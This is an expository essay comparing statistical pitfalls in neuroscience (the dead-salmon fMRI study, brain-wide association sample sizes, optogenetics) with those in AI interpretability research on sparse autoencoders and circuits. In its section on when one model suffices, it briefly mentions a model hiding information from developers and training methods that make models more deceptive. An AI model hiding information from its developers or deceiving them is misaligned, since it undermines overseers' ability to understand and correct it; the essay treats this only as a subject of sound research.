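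Kanwisher told Science News that many published fMRI findings probably wouldn't replicate, and that it takes many years to establish that a region has a particular function. The audits are consistent with both remarks. They give good reasons to distrust a single study with weak statistics, but they don't count against a finding that many labs and several instruments support.

### Random networks as dead salmon

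Interpretability researchers can build a null control much more easily than neuroscientists can. They keep a network's architecture and replace its trained weights with random numbers. The resulting network has learned nothing, so a method meant to reveal what a network has learned should find little in it.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues audited saliency maps for false positives in 2018. These maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision, but some still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights. People had judged the maps by whether they highlighted sensible parts of the image, and a map can do that by picking out visible edges and objects.

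Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
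- the trained model with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the learned vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a control in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that even the same word never looked the same twice.

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. Using only the description, the model had to distinguish passages with the right tokens highlighted from passages with the wrong tokens highlighted. In the largest model, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about equally, while the control scored near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one.

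Unlike the salmon's brain, a random language model still contains real structure for the autoencoder to find, because its input is ordinary text. Suppose an input vector is *x* = *Dz*, where only a few entries of *z* are active, perhaps one for each concept in the text. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves the same few entries active. A real network also has steps that aren't simple multiplication, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations these didn't destroy the structure and may even have made it sparser. A feature that responds to the word "cat" in a random model therefore correctly indicates that the text contains "cat".

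The result is stronger evidence against the score than against the autoencoder. A high score shows that a person or a model can describe what activates a feature, but the feature may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues separated these two cases by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer.

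In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version they fixed each feature's direction at random, and in another they fixed the pattern that decides when a feature is active. A third version let directions move only within a limited angle of their random starting points. On real activations from small open models, these restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 against the trained ones' 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe their features, 0.69 against 0.72 for matching known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

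The third version is a weaker control than the other two. Its limit is a cosine similarity of 0.8, or an angle of about 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction can stay within that limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, so it can still learn a lot.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the fourth type found nearly all of them, while another found 3 out of 3,200. Real activations may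 not resemble the artificial ones, but the result strongly supports Karvonen and colleagues' warning about judging dictionaries by reconstruction.

### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues show how a sloppy analysis can find "sentiment" in a random network. They fed 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, an early language model, after randomising its weights. They summarised each layer's activations as a set of numbers and tested each number for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several correlations had a *p*-value below 0.05 and so passed as significant, just as some of the salmon's voxels had. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove them.

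A probing classifier on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance. No such correction accounts for this result, because words like "awful" produce distinctive activations even in a random network, and the classifier can learn from them.

Their proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones. Researchers calculate a score *T* for the trained network, such as a classifier's accuracy, then apply the same method to *B* randomised copies. The *p*-value is

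*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 of 100 random copies match or beat the trained network, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08. If none does, *p* is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three claims about language models, each with 100 random copies:

| What the classifier predicted | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
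|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, in BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better, though later layers came closer |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Well above guessing | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of named places, in Pythia-160M | Far better, even at the input | Final layers significantly better |

For the third claim, they kept the learned input vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. So the model builds up some geographic information in its later layers, but much of what a classifier finds there was already in the input vectors.

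This answer is more useful than "the model represents space", and it depends on which parts the researchers randomise. Other controls include shuffling the labels, randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained model. Several of these take very little computing.

The test still has a false positive rate of 5%, although Méloux and colleagues come close to suggesting that it rules false positives out. Testing every layer also brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a *p*-value of at most 0.05/12, about 0.004, in each. With 100 random copies, the lowest possible value is 0.01, so no layer could pass. The researchers would need at least 239 copies.

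### Several explanations for the same data

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem than the false positives in the salmon study, because the data often fit more than one explanation. Even a perfect correction for false positives would still leave several. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability.

Their example is a tiny network with one input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit responsible by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output still equals *X*:

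| Circuit | Correct on ordinary inputs | Predicts the effect of forcing *A* to 1 | Predicts the effect of forcing *B* to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| *B* alone | Yes | No | Yes |
| *A* and *B* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

Three circuits predict the output perfectly on ordinary inputs, so more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest doesn't help, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally simple. But if the researcher forces *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the output becomes 1, and the circuit containing only *B* wrongly predicts 0. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units.

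Larger networks have the same kind of redundancy, which is one reason ablating an apparently important component may change little. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of small networks that found many incompatible explanations for one behaviour, even when the weights were random. They recommend that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than whichever one their method produced.

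They are right that this differs from a missing correction, but they overstate the contrast with neuroscience. Reverse inference has the same problem, since an active insula fits many accounts of what a person is thinking. So does interpreting the BOLD signal, because different combinations of blood flow and oxygen use can produce the same reading. Neuroscientists fixed the problem in the salmon study with software they already had, but these two problems remain difficult.

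Interpretability researchers can also resolve this ambiguity more easily than neuroscientists, because intervening on a model is so easy. Some of the ambiguity in published circuits may therefore come from running too few kinds of experiment, and researchers could reduce it without new theory. The tiny network was easy because the two interventions to try were obvious. In a large model, a backup pathway may become active only on certain inputs, and nobody yet has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

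## Replicating links between brain and behaviour in large samples

Researchers have to repeat a study on new people to learn whether a published effect is as strong as it looked, because null controls can't show this. Some of the best evidence from such replications concerns brain-wide association studies, in which researchers scan a group of people, measure a trait such as intelligence or anxiety in each person, and look for places in the brain where the scan measurements vary with the trait.

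The scan measure might be the thickness of the cortex at one point or the functional connectivity between two regions. Functional connectivity is how closely the regions' BOLD signals rise and fall together, usually while the person lies still. A brain divided into 394 regions has 394 × 393/2 = 77,421 pairs, so one scan yields tens of thousands of numbers. Researchers calculate the correlation *r* between each number and the trait across people. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, 1 or −1 means a perfect one, and *r*² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

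### What 50,000 people showed

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three of the largest collections of brain scans:

| Dataset | People | Ages | Resting scan per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes |
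| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes |

Their main analysis covered the 3,928 ABCD children who kept their heads still enough, because head movement can distort the measurements. Across about 11 million combinations of scan measure and trait, the median absolute correlation was 0.01, and only 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. When the team cut all three datasets to 900 people each, the correlations with cognitive ability had a similar spread in all of them, so the weak links weren't peculiar to children or to one scanner.

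A typical brain-imaging study has about 25 participants. To test how often links between brain and behaviour replicate, Marek and colleagues drew pairs of samples of various sizes and counted a link as replicated if it was significant and in the same direction in both. About 5% of links replicated with fewer than 500 people per sample, and 25% with 1,964, the largest size they could test. A link has to be detected in both samples to replicate, so if it has a 50% chance of being detected in each, it will replicate only about 25% of the time.

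### Why small samples mislead

Two random groups of people will give different correlations even if nothing is wrong with the scans or the analysis. If the true correlation is close to zero, 95% of samples of *n* people will give a value within about

±tanh(1.96/√(*n* − 3))

of it. The function tanh hardly changes small numbers, so the interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size:

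| People | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.40 |
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 500 | ±0.09 |
| 2,000 | ±0.04 |

A lab with 25 volunteers could easily find a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 where the true value is 0.06. Such errors would average out if every lab published its result. But journals prefer significant results, and with 25 people a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

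Suppose 1,000 labs each scan 25 people to study a link between brain and behaviour whose true correlation is 0.06. About 58 will get a significant result. All of these will report a correlation at least six times too strong, and about 12 will get its direction wrong. If the same labs each scanned 2,000 people, roughly three-quarters would get a significant result, and the average correlation among those results would be just under 0.07.

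The inflated figures also mislead researchers planning the next study. A lab that believes the correlation is 0.40 will calculate that it needs 47 people for an 80% chance of detecting the link. If the true correlation is 0.06, a study of that size has about a 7% chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons, which eliminated the false positives in the dead salmon scan, makes this problem worse. In a small sample, only the most exaggerated correlations can pass the stricter threshold. Marek and colleagues calculated that detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80% probability requires about 2,200 people without correction and 9,500 with it.

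These problems don't apply to all fMRI research. Comparing a person's brain during a task with the same brain at rest usually reveals much larger effects, and Marek and colleagues found that 25 people were enough to map how the average brain is organised. Brain damage can also have effects large enough to show up in small samples.

### How many people are enough

Marek and colleagues' estimates may be too optimistic for studies that test each connection separately. They had treated a large sample as the whole population, then drawn smaller samples from it. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, applied this method to pure noise from 1,000 simulated people. Some correlations were significant by chance, and they kept reappearing in the new samples because those were drawn from the same 1,000 people.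 The method gave a 63% probability of detecting these nonexistent effects, when it should have been 5%.

The bias largely disappears if each smaller sample contains no more than a tenth of the people in the original. Only the UK Biobank is large enough to meet that condition with samples of several thousand. There, Marek and colleagues' own figures give about a 1% chance of detecting a typical link with 4,000 people and a strict threshold, compared with 68% for a similar number of ABCD children. Burns and colleagues conclude that such studies need tens of thousands of people. Their noise simulation is hard to dispute, though the Biobank's short scans could explain some of the gap between the two datasets.

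Other critics thought Marek and colleagues had been too pessimistic about multivariate studies, which combine many connections into one prediction. Researchers fit a weight to each connection in one group of people, then use the weighted sum to predict the trait in a different group. The sum can predict the trait better than any single connection because it adds up many weak signals. In Marek and colleagues' data, the best single connection had a correlation of 0.16 with crystallised intelligence (roughly, acquired knowledge), but a multivariate model's predictions had a correlation of 0.39.

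In *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) applied a different multivariate method to brain-wide association studies (BWAS) using data from the Human Connectome Project. The method gave replicable results with 75 to 500 people for five of the six traits they tried. They also objected to Marek and colleagues measuring inflation by comparing a model's fit to its training data with its accuracy on new people. Careful researchers already use cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the sample to test the model on.

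Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) replied by running Spisak and colleagues' code on the larger and more varied ABCD sample. Of 64 combinations of trait and scan measure, 31% replicated with 1,000 people, 14% with 500 and none with 75. They pointed out that five of the six traits were closely related cognitive tests and the sixth was age. They also doubted that cross-validation was enough protection. In a contest to identify autism from brain scans, entrants' cross-validated scores improved the longer they worked with the data, but the models with the best scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

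Both teams accept that strong links can replicate in a few hundred people. Spisak and colleagues are right that there is no universal minimum sample size, but someone choosing a new trait can't know in advance whether its link to the brain is strong, so the ABCD results are the better guide for them. The problem persists in current work. The 2026 paper *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* re-examines an earlier study of personality and urges caution, but doesn't conclude that no link exists.

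### Better designs and longer scans

Researchers can also make a link easier to detect by choosing different people. If a brain measure changes by *β* for each unit of a trait, the correlation is

*r* = *βs*/√(*β*²*s*² + *e*²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the trait in the sample and *e* is that of everything else affecting the brain measure. Suppose *r* is 0.10 in a random sample. If the researchers recruit more people with very high and very low scores, so that *s* doubles, *r* rises to about 0.20 and they need only about a quarter as many people. The biology is the same, so they have to adjust the result before applying it to the general population.

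In *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) analysed 77,695 scans from 63 studies and tested this idea on several large datasets. Reliably detecting the link between age and total grey matter volume took about 200 people if most were near the middle of the age range, but fewer than 100 if the sample favoured the youngest and oldest. In the ABCD data, recruiting from the extremes strengthened 72% of the links they tested. A lab could give many people a cheap online test and scan only the highest and lowest scorers, though it might miss a link in which both extremes differ from the middle.

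Scanning the same people again, months or years later, greatly strengthened the link between age and grey matter volume but weakened the links for many other traits. A child's test score may drop after a bad night's sleep while their grey matter volume stays the same. Common statistical models average these unrelated changes within a child with the real differences between children. Kang and colleagues recommend estimating the two separately.

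Noisy measurement also weakens correlations. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result for the same person, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the ABCD data, the reliability of connectivity is 0.48. If a trait measure has a reliability of 0.90 and the trait's true correlation with connectivity is 0.20, the expected measured correlation is 0.20 × √(0.90 × 0.48), or about 0.13. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* reports that with highly reliable measures of a trait, a sample of hundreds of people can sometimes be as useful as one of thousands.

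Longer scans are one way to reduce the noise. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, predicted 76 traits from nine datasets while varying the number of people and the minutes of scanning per person. Up to about 20 minutes, doubling the scan time helped almost as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helped more. In one case, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave an accuracy of 0.33. Scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, while scanning the original 200 for about four times as long raised it only to 0.40.

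They explain this by dividing the error into two parts, one proportional to 1/*N* and the other to 1/(*NT*). Longer scans shrink only the second part, because they measure each person more precisely but add no information about anyone else. Longer scans can still save money, since each new volunteer has to be recruited and tested as well as scanned. On average, 30-minute scans were the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, costing 22% less than 10-minute ones.

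### Scanning a few people intensively

Some questions don't require many people. For *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) scanned seven adults at rest for 3 to 30 hours each. Textbooks show the motor cortex as a continuous map of the body, from foot to face, based on electrical stimulation experiments that began in the 1930s. In all seven adults, Gordon and colleagues found three areas that interrupted this map and were strongly connected to a network involved in planning actions. The pattern reappeared in separate scans of the same people.

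The researchers then found the same pattern in group averages from the three datasets that Marek and colleagues had used. It was fainter there, but easier to see once they knew what to look for. This is a good example of compounding, since a small, intensive study supplied a specific prediction that researchers could then confirm in large datasets.

Buehler, Zhang and Roiser (2025), in *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression*, discuss a study that also used this approach with patients, scanning people with depression up to 62 times over a year and a half. Intensive scanning measures each person more precisely but is a poor way to learn how people differ. *The intrinsic time tracker*, which followed one man and one woman for 30 days, makes the same point about its own results.

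### A million prompts to one model

Interpretability researchers usually have plenty of prompts and very few models. How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose they want to know how much ablating a certain kind of component lowers accuracy in language models generally, and they average the effect over *M* models with *P* prompts each. If the effect varies between models with standard deviation *σ*ₘ and between prompts with standard deviation *σ*ₚ, the standard error of the average is

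√(*σ*ₘ²/*M* + *σ*ₚ²/(*MP*))

The two terms have the same form as those of Ooi and colleagues, with models in place of people and prompts in place of minutes. If *σ*ₘ is 10 percentage points and *σ*ₚ is 50, the results are:

| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10.0 points |
| 25 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Testing one model on a thousand times as many prompts barely improves the estimate, while testing 25 models gives a far better one with a fortieth as many prompts in total. A researcher with one model is also unlikely to notice the problem, because the data vary only between prompts, and that variation suggests a standard error of 0.05 points, which is 200 times too small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes reporting interpretability findings as statistical estimates with their uncertainty. For a claim about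 models in general, that uncertainty has to include the differences between models.

Olah points out that everyone can study the same model, which makes it easy to check another group's measurements. The drawback is that the results describe only that model, however many papers are written about it.

### Which findings reappear

The most thorough repetition so far retrained the tool, a sparse autoencoder, rather than the model. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed on the activations of one language model. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if the paired directions were within about 45 degrees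 of each other. This limit is generous because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored well in an automated test. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that another training run would find the same feature.

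Retraining an autoencoder on the same language model with a different random seed is like scanning one person twice. It tests the reliability of the instrument, not whether a second language model would have the same features. Reliability also depends on the kind of autoencoder and its size. Earlier work on GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and an older design, found that more than 90% of features were shared. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an autoencoder with only 15 features, of which an average of 93% matched between any two of five training runs. The trend towards lower agreement in larger dictionaries is discouraging for those with millions of features. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction.

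Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Most turned up in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words.

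The unstable features differed between runs, but together they filled much the same subspace, or region of the activation space, each time, much as two surveyors could describe the same field using differently angled grids. The unstable features therefore contain some reproducible information, though less than it may seem. By one measure, their subspace has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so knowing that a concept lies somewhere inside it doesn't narrow down its location much.

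Hu and colleagues cite evidence, partly from Tigges and colleagues (2024), that a circuit's algorithm can persist through training and across model sizes. This evidence is closer to replication in new people than retraining an autoencoder is. But researchers have to decide what counts as the same algorithm, and a loose enough description will fit almost any circuit. In a fair test, they would fix the description after studying one model, then use it to predict the effects of specific interventions in others.

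When Marek and colleagues split the ABCD children into two halves, they kept siblings in the same half so that family resemblance couldn't make the halves agree. Similarly, AI models of different sizes from one developer often share training data and architecture, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among models from developers who made different choices.

### When one model is enough

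A company that wants to know why its chatbot gives dangerous advice needs to study only that chatbot, on a large, realistic sample of the prompts that users will send. It should still check that its findings don't depend on an autoencoder's random seed, and recheck them whenever it retrains the model. One model is also enough to show that a behaviour is possible, such as hiding information from developers, even if many other models don't do it.

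Broader claims need more variety, and what has to vary depends on the claim:

| Claim | What researchers need to vary |
|---|---|
| This component causes this deployed model to refuse requests | Prompts, and the tool's random seed |
| A network can learn this algorithm | Nothing, if the finding passes null controls |
| This training method makes models more deceptive | Training runs with and without the method, with several seeds each |
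| Larger models do this more | Several models at each size |
| Language models in general work this way | Developers, training data, architectures and sizes |

A circuit found in every model of a small sample may still be missing from many other models. If researchers find a circuit in all ten independently chosen models, the share of models without it could still be as high as 26%, because at that share all ten would have the circuit about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With five models, the figure is 45%.

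Few groups can afford to train even ten large models, so claims about the most capable systems will often rest on one or two models. Gordon and colleagues' approach is useful here. Researchers could study one model in great detail, turn what they find into a precise prediction, and test only that prediction on as many other models as they can get. The first step takes most of the effort, and open models make the second fairly easy. A prediction that fails in most of the other models could still be true of the original.

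## Switching neurons on and off with light

A correlation between brain and behaviour can replicate in thousands of people without being causal. To test whether neurons cause a behaviour, researchers have to change the neurons' activity. Current from an electrode can excite neurons, but it affects many kinds of cell near the electrode's tip. Optogenetics lets researchers excite or silence one kind of neuron with light, within milliseconds and without directly affecting other kinds of cell nearby.

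### How the method works

An optogenetic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a light-sensitive protein, called an opsin. Channelrhodopsin-2, from a green alga, sits in the cell's membrane and holds a molecule called retinal, which changes shape when it absorbs blue light. The protein then opens a channel, positively charged ions rush in and the neuron spikes. To silence neurons, researchers use light-driven pumps instead, such as halorhodopsin, which moves chloride into the cell, or archaerhodopsin, which moves protons out.
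2. They deliver the opsin's gene to the chosen cells. Usually they inject a virus carrying the gene and a promoter, a stretch of DNA that is active only in certain cell types. They can also use mice bred to make an enzyme called Cre in one type of neuron, and inject a virus whose gene works only where Cre is present.
3. They guide laser light into the brain through a thin optical fibre.
4. They compare the animal's behaviour with the light on and off. They also test animals that receive the light but not the opsin, because light warms tissue and the animal may see it.

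If switching on a group of neurons with light makes a mouse start eating, activity in those neurons is enough to trigger eating under those conditions. To learn whether eating depends on them, researchers have to silence them, and the result can change if the brain has time to recover.

### From pond algae to neurons

The first opsins came from research unrelated to brains. In 1971 Dieter Oesterhelt and Walther Stoeckenius discovered bacteriorhodopsin, a light-driven pump in a salt-loving microbe, according to *Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*. Peter Hegemann studied how a single-celled alga swims towards light, and in the 1990s he showed that its eyespot converts light into an electrical signal almost instantly. Georg Nagel then used Hegemann's gene to produce its protein in frog eggs, where the two found that the protein was itself the channel, according to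 AJMC's *3 Scientists Share Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for Optogenetics* (2026). In *From channelrhodopsins to optogenetics*, Hegemann and Nagel (2013) recalled that they hadn't expected such work to interest readers of a medical journal.

Neuroscientists already had other ways to control neurons with light. In 2002 Gero Miesenböck's lab did it with three fruit fly genes, but the neurons took from hundreds of milliseconds to seconds to respond, according to *Molecular Tools for Targeted Control of Nerve Cell Electrical Activity. Part I*. Channelrhodopsin-2 needs only one gene and works in milliseconds. Mammalian brains also turned out to already contain enough retinal for it to work.

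*The Birth of Optogenetics* (Boyden, 2011) describes the first test at Stanford. At about 1 a.m. on 4 August 2004, Edward Boyden, then a graduate student, shone pulses of blue light on a cultured neuron that contained the protein. This was the first cell he tried, and it fired precisely in time with the pulses. He, Karl Deisseroth and their colleagues published the result a year later. Boyden's lab later found that bacteriorhodopsin could silence neurons fairly well, so neuroscientists could perhaps have used opsins decades earlier.

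In October 2026, Deisseroth, Hegemann and Nagel won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, which at most three people can share. *Another Nobel Prize, Another Controversy* (2026) reports complaints that Boyden, the first author of the 2005 paper, was left out.

Zhuo-Hua Pan, a vision scientist at Wayne State University, may have a stronger claim to have been first. Scientific American's *He May Have Invented One of Neuroscience's Biggest Advances* reports that he made cultured retinal neurons respond to light with channelrhodopsin in February 2004, six months before Boyden's experiment. By that autumn he had done the same in the eyes of living rats. Two journals rejected his paper before it appeared in April 2006, eight months after the Stanford one. An editor told Pan that Boyden and his colleagues had presented a new technology for neuroscience in general, while his own paper dealt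 only with restoring vision. A Stanford spokesman called Pan's study "a far cry" from the precise control that the 2005 paper had demonstrated.

The dispute matters more to the people involved than to the history of the tool. At least four groups, in the United States and Japan, were trying to put channelrhodopsin into neurons, and all published within about three years of the protein's description. If Boyden's experiment had failed, another lab would probably have introduced the method soon after. This is good evidence for Bickle's view that a new tool can set off rapid progress, and also for compounding, because all four groups built on the same research on algae.

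### Why so many labs adopted it

By 2011, according to Boyden, many hundreds of labs were using optogenetics. A complete setup could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. His lab posted instructions online, let visitors watch experiments and sent its DNA to a non-profit repository, often before publishing. Other labs bred mice whose neurons already made channelrhodopsin. Hegemann and Nagel had also supplied the gene to researchers around the world. *Premio Nobel de Fisiología o Medicina 2026* reports that by 2006 the gene had worked in the retinas of blind mice, the spinal cords of living chick embryos and slices of mouse brain.

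Sharing was one reason for the rapid spread. Another was that the same few channels could control almost any neuron, as *Lights up on the embryonic dance*, a review for developmental biologists, points out. In much of cell biology, researchers need a new light-sensitive tool for each protein they want to control, and progress there has been slower.

Interpretability tools differ in how easily they transfer between models. Code for steering or patching works on almost any open model with small changes. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained for a particular model, and usually for a particular layer, so its features can't simply be reused in another model.

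### Reactivating a memory and a perception

In 2012, Susumu Tonegawa's lab at MIT published one of the best-known optogenetic experiments, which reactivated a fear memory in mice. *2026 Nobel Prize in Medicine Honors Breakthrough* (Lucas, 2026) also uses this example. The researchers engineered mice so that neurons active in part of the hippocampus during a chosen period would start to make channelrhodopsin. A drug in the food blocked this tagging until the researchers removed it. They then gave the mice foot shocks in one box and later moved them to a different box, where nothing bad had happened. When the researchers used light to activate the tagged neurons, the mice froze, as frightened mice do.

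The controls make this result convincing. Light didn't cause freezing in mice that had never received a shock, even though they had a similar share of tagged cells. It also had no effect in shocked mice whose tagged cells made a fluorescent protein instead of channelrhodopsin, so heat and visible light couldn't explain the freezing. Finally, the researchers tagged cells while mice explored a harmless box, and shocked the same mice in a different box. Reactivating those cells didn't make the mice freeze, so the effect depended on which cells the light excited.

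In 2019 Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues stimulated individually chosen neurons in the visual cortex of mice trained to respond to one visual pattern and ignore another. They identified groups of neurons that fired together when a mouse saw the pattern it was trained to respond to. Stimulating just two well-chosen neurons in a group could activate the rest and improve the mouse's performance, and could even trigger the trained response when no pattern was on the screen. Stimulating neurons that weren't selective for either pattern made performance worse.

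Both experiments depended on recording or tagging natural activity first. The researchers then stimulated cells that had already been active together, so they could predict specifically what the animal would do.

### Light and electrodes on one device

Researchers who excite neurons without also recording can't tell how the surrounding circuit responds. Stimulating neurons with light while recording has been difficult. *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, a 2025 study of mice, excluded animals that needed so much laser power to show the behaviour that the light interfered with the Neuropixels recording. Such exclusions could make a circuit look easier to trigger than it is.

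*Neuropixels Opto* (Lakunina, Socha and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that combines recording and light stimulation on one shank, with 960 recording sites and 28 light emitters, half blue and half red. The lasers stay outside the brain, and channels on the chip guide their light down the shank. Shining light directly onto ordinary Neuropixels sites can produce a false signal of more than 1,000 microvolts. The prototype's emitters point away from the sites, and its false signal was about 30 microvolts.

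To test the device, the team gave neurons in the mouse visual cortex an opsin that responds to red light, then turned on one emitter at a time. Across 13 insertions in three mice, the neurons that responded spanned about 150 micrometres of depth on average, and the emitters were 100 micrometres apart. The light had no effect in the hippocampus, where the neurons lacked the opsin, or in a mouse that had never received the virus.

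In a second experiment, researchers put an excitatory opsin mainly into inhibitory neurons. Light made some neurons fire more and others less. Most of those that fired more had the narrow spikes typical of one class of inhibitory cell, while most of those that fired less were excitatory. If the researchers had watched only the mouse's behaviour, they could easily have attributed an effect to the neurons they stimulated when it came from the neurons those cells silenced.

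The device can also identify a cell's type, which electrodes alone can't do. If researchers give the opsin to only one cell type, any recorded neuron that responds immediately to light probably belongs to that type. The team tagged 294 cells this way in three deep brain areas, according to The Transmitter's *‘Perturb and record’ optogenetics probe aims precision spotlight at brain structures*.

Neuropixels Opto clearly passes the reuse test for compounding, since it combines the electronics of Neuropixels 1.0, the two-column layout of version 2.0, opsins from other labs and updated versions of existing recording software. It also offers a measured gain, because the team added light emitters without losing recording quality. In the visual cortex it yielded 0.23 neurons per site, compared with 0.22 for Neuropixels 1.0 in recordings from ten labs selected by the same quality standards. But the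 paper's main experiments don't compare it directly with earlier devices that combine light and recording.

It is too early to say whether findings made with the device will hold up. The first experiments mostly confirmed effects that neuroscientists already expected, which is sensible for a new instrument. In the preprint, Lakunina, Socha and colleagues (2025) called the device "an unprecedented tool". The published paper more cautiously calls it "a promising tool" and reports light measurements from 31 devices instead of 14.

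Only about 2% of the red laser light and 0.24% of the blue reaches the prototype's emitters. At high power, blue light leaked from the wrong emitters, so the team used red light for experiments that needed strong light and precise aim. The prototype can currently turn on only one emitter of each colour at a time.

### Heat, spread and unnatural activity

Some earlier devices had miniature LEDs inside the brain, which can warm the tissue by 0.5 to 1.5°C because they turn only 1% to 3% of their power into light. Keeping the light source outside the brain reduces this heating. Researchers can also repeat the experiment in animals without the opsin to check whether heat alone could explain a result.

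Light typically affects a region 10 to 100 times larger than the region that electrodes record, according to *Self-assembled multifunctional neural probes for precise integration of optogenetics and electrophysiology* (Zou, Tian and colleagues, 2021). The exact size of the affected region is hard to calculate because estimates of the light needed to activate channelrhodopsin-2 range from 1 to 10 milliwatts per square millimetre, and a much larger volume receives at least 1 than receives at least 10. The 150-micrometre spread measured with Neuropixels Opto is a minimum, because the device records only some of the neurons that the light activates.

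Even perfectly aimed light may drive the brain into a state it never enters by itself. A flash can make thousands of neurons fire together when they would normally fire at different times or in different combinations. If the animal then behaves differently, those neurons can affect the behaviour, but they may not do so in ordinary life. Stimulating cells that were previously active together, as in the memory experiment, only partly answers this objection, because the researchers still decided when and how fast those cells fired.

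Silencing neurons avoids some of these problems, because it is normal for a neuron to be quiet. But silencing a whole population at once may be as unnatural as exciting it. The evidence is best when several imperfect interventions support the same conclusion.

### Medical use in 2026

Doctors have used optogenetics mainly to treat blindness. Patients with retinitis pigmentosa lose the retina's light-sensing cells but keep other retinal cells, which an opsin can make sensitive to light. The patients wear goggles that film their surroundings and project the images onto the retina. AJMC reports that some blind patients have partly regained their sight and that several trials are under way.

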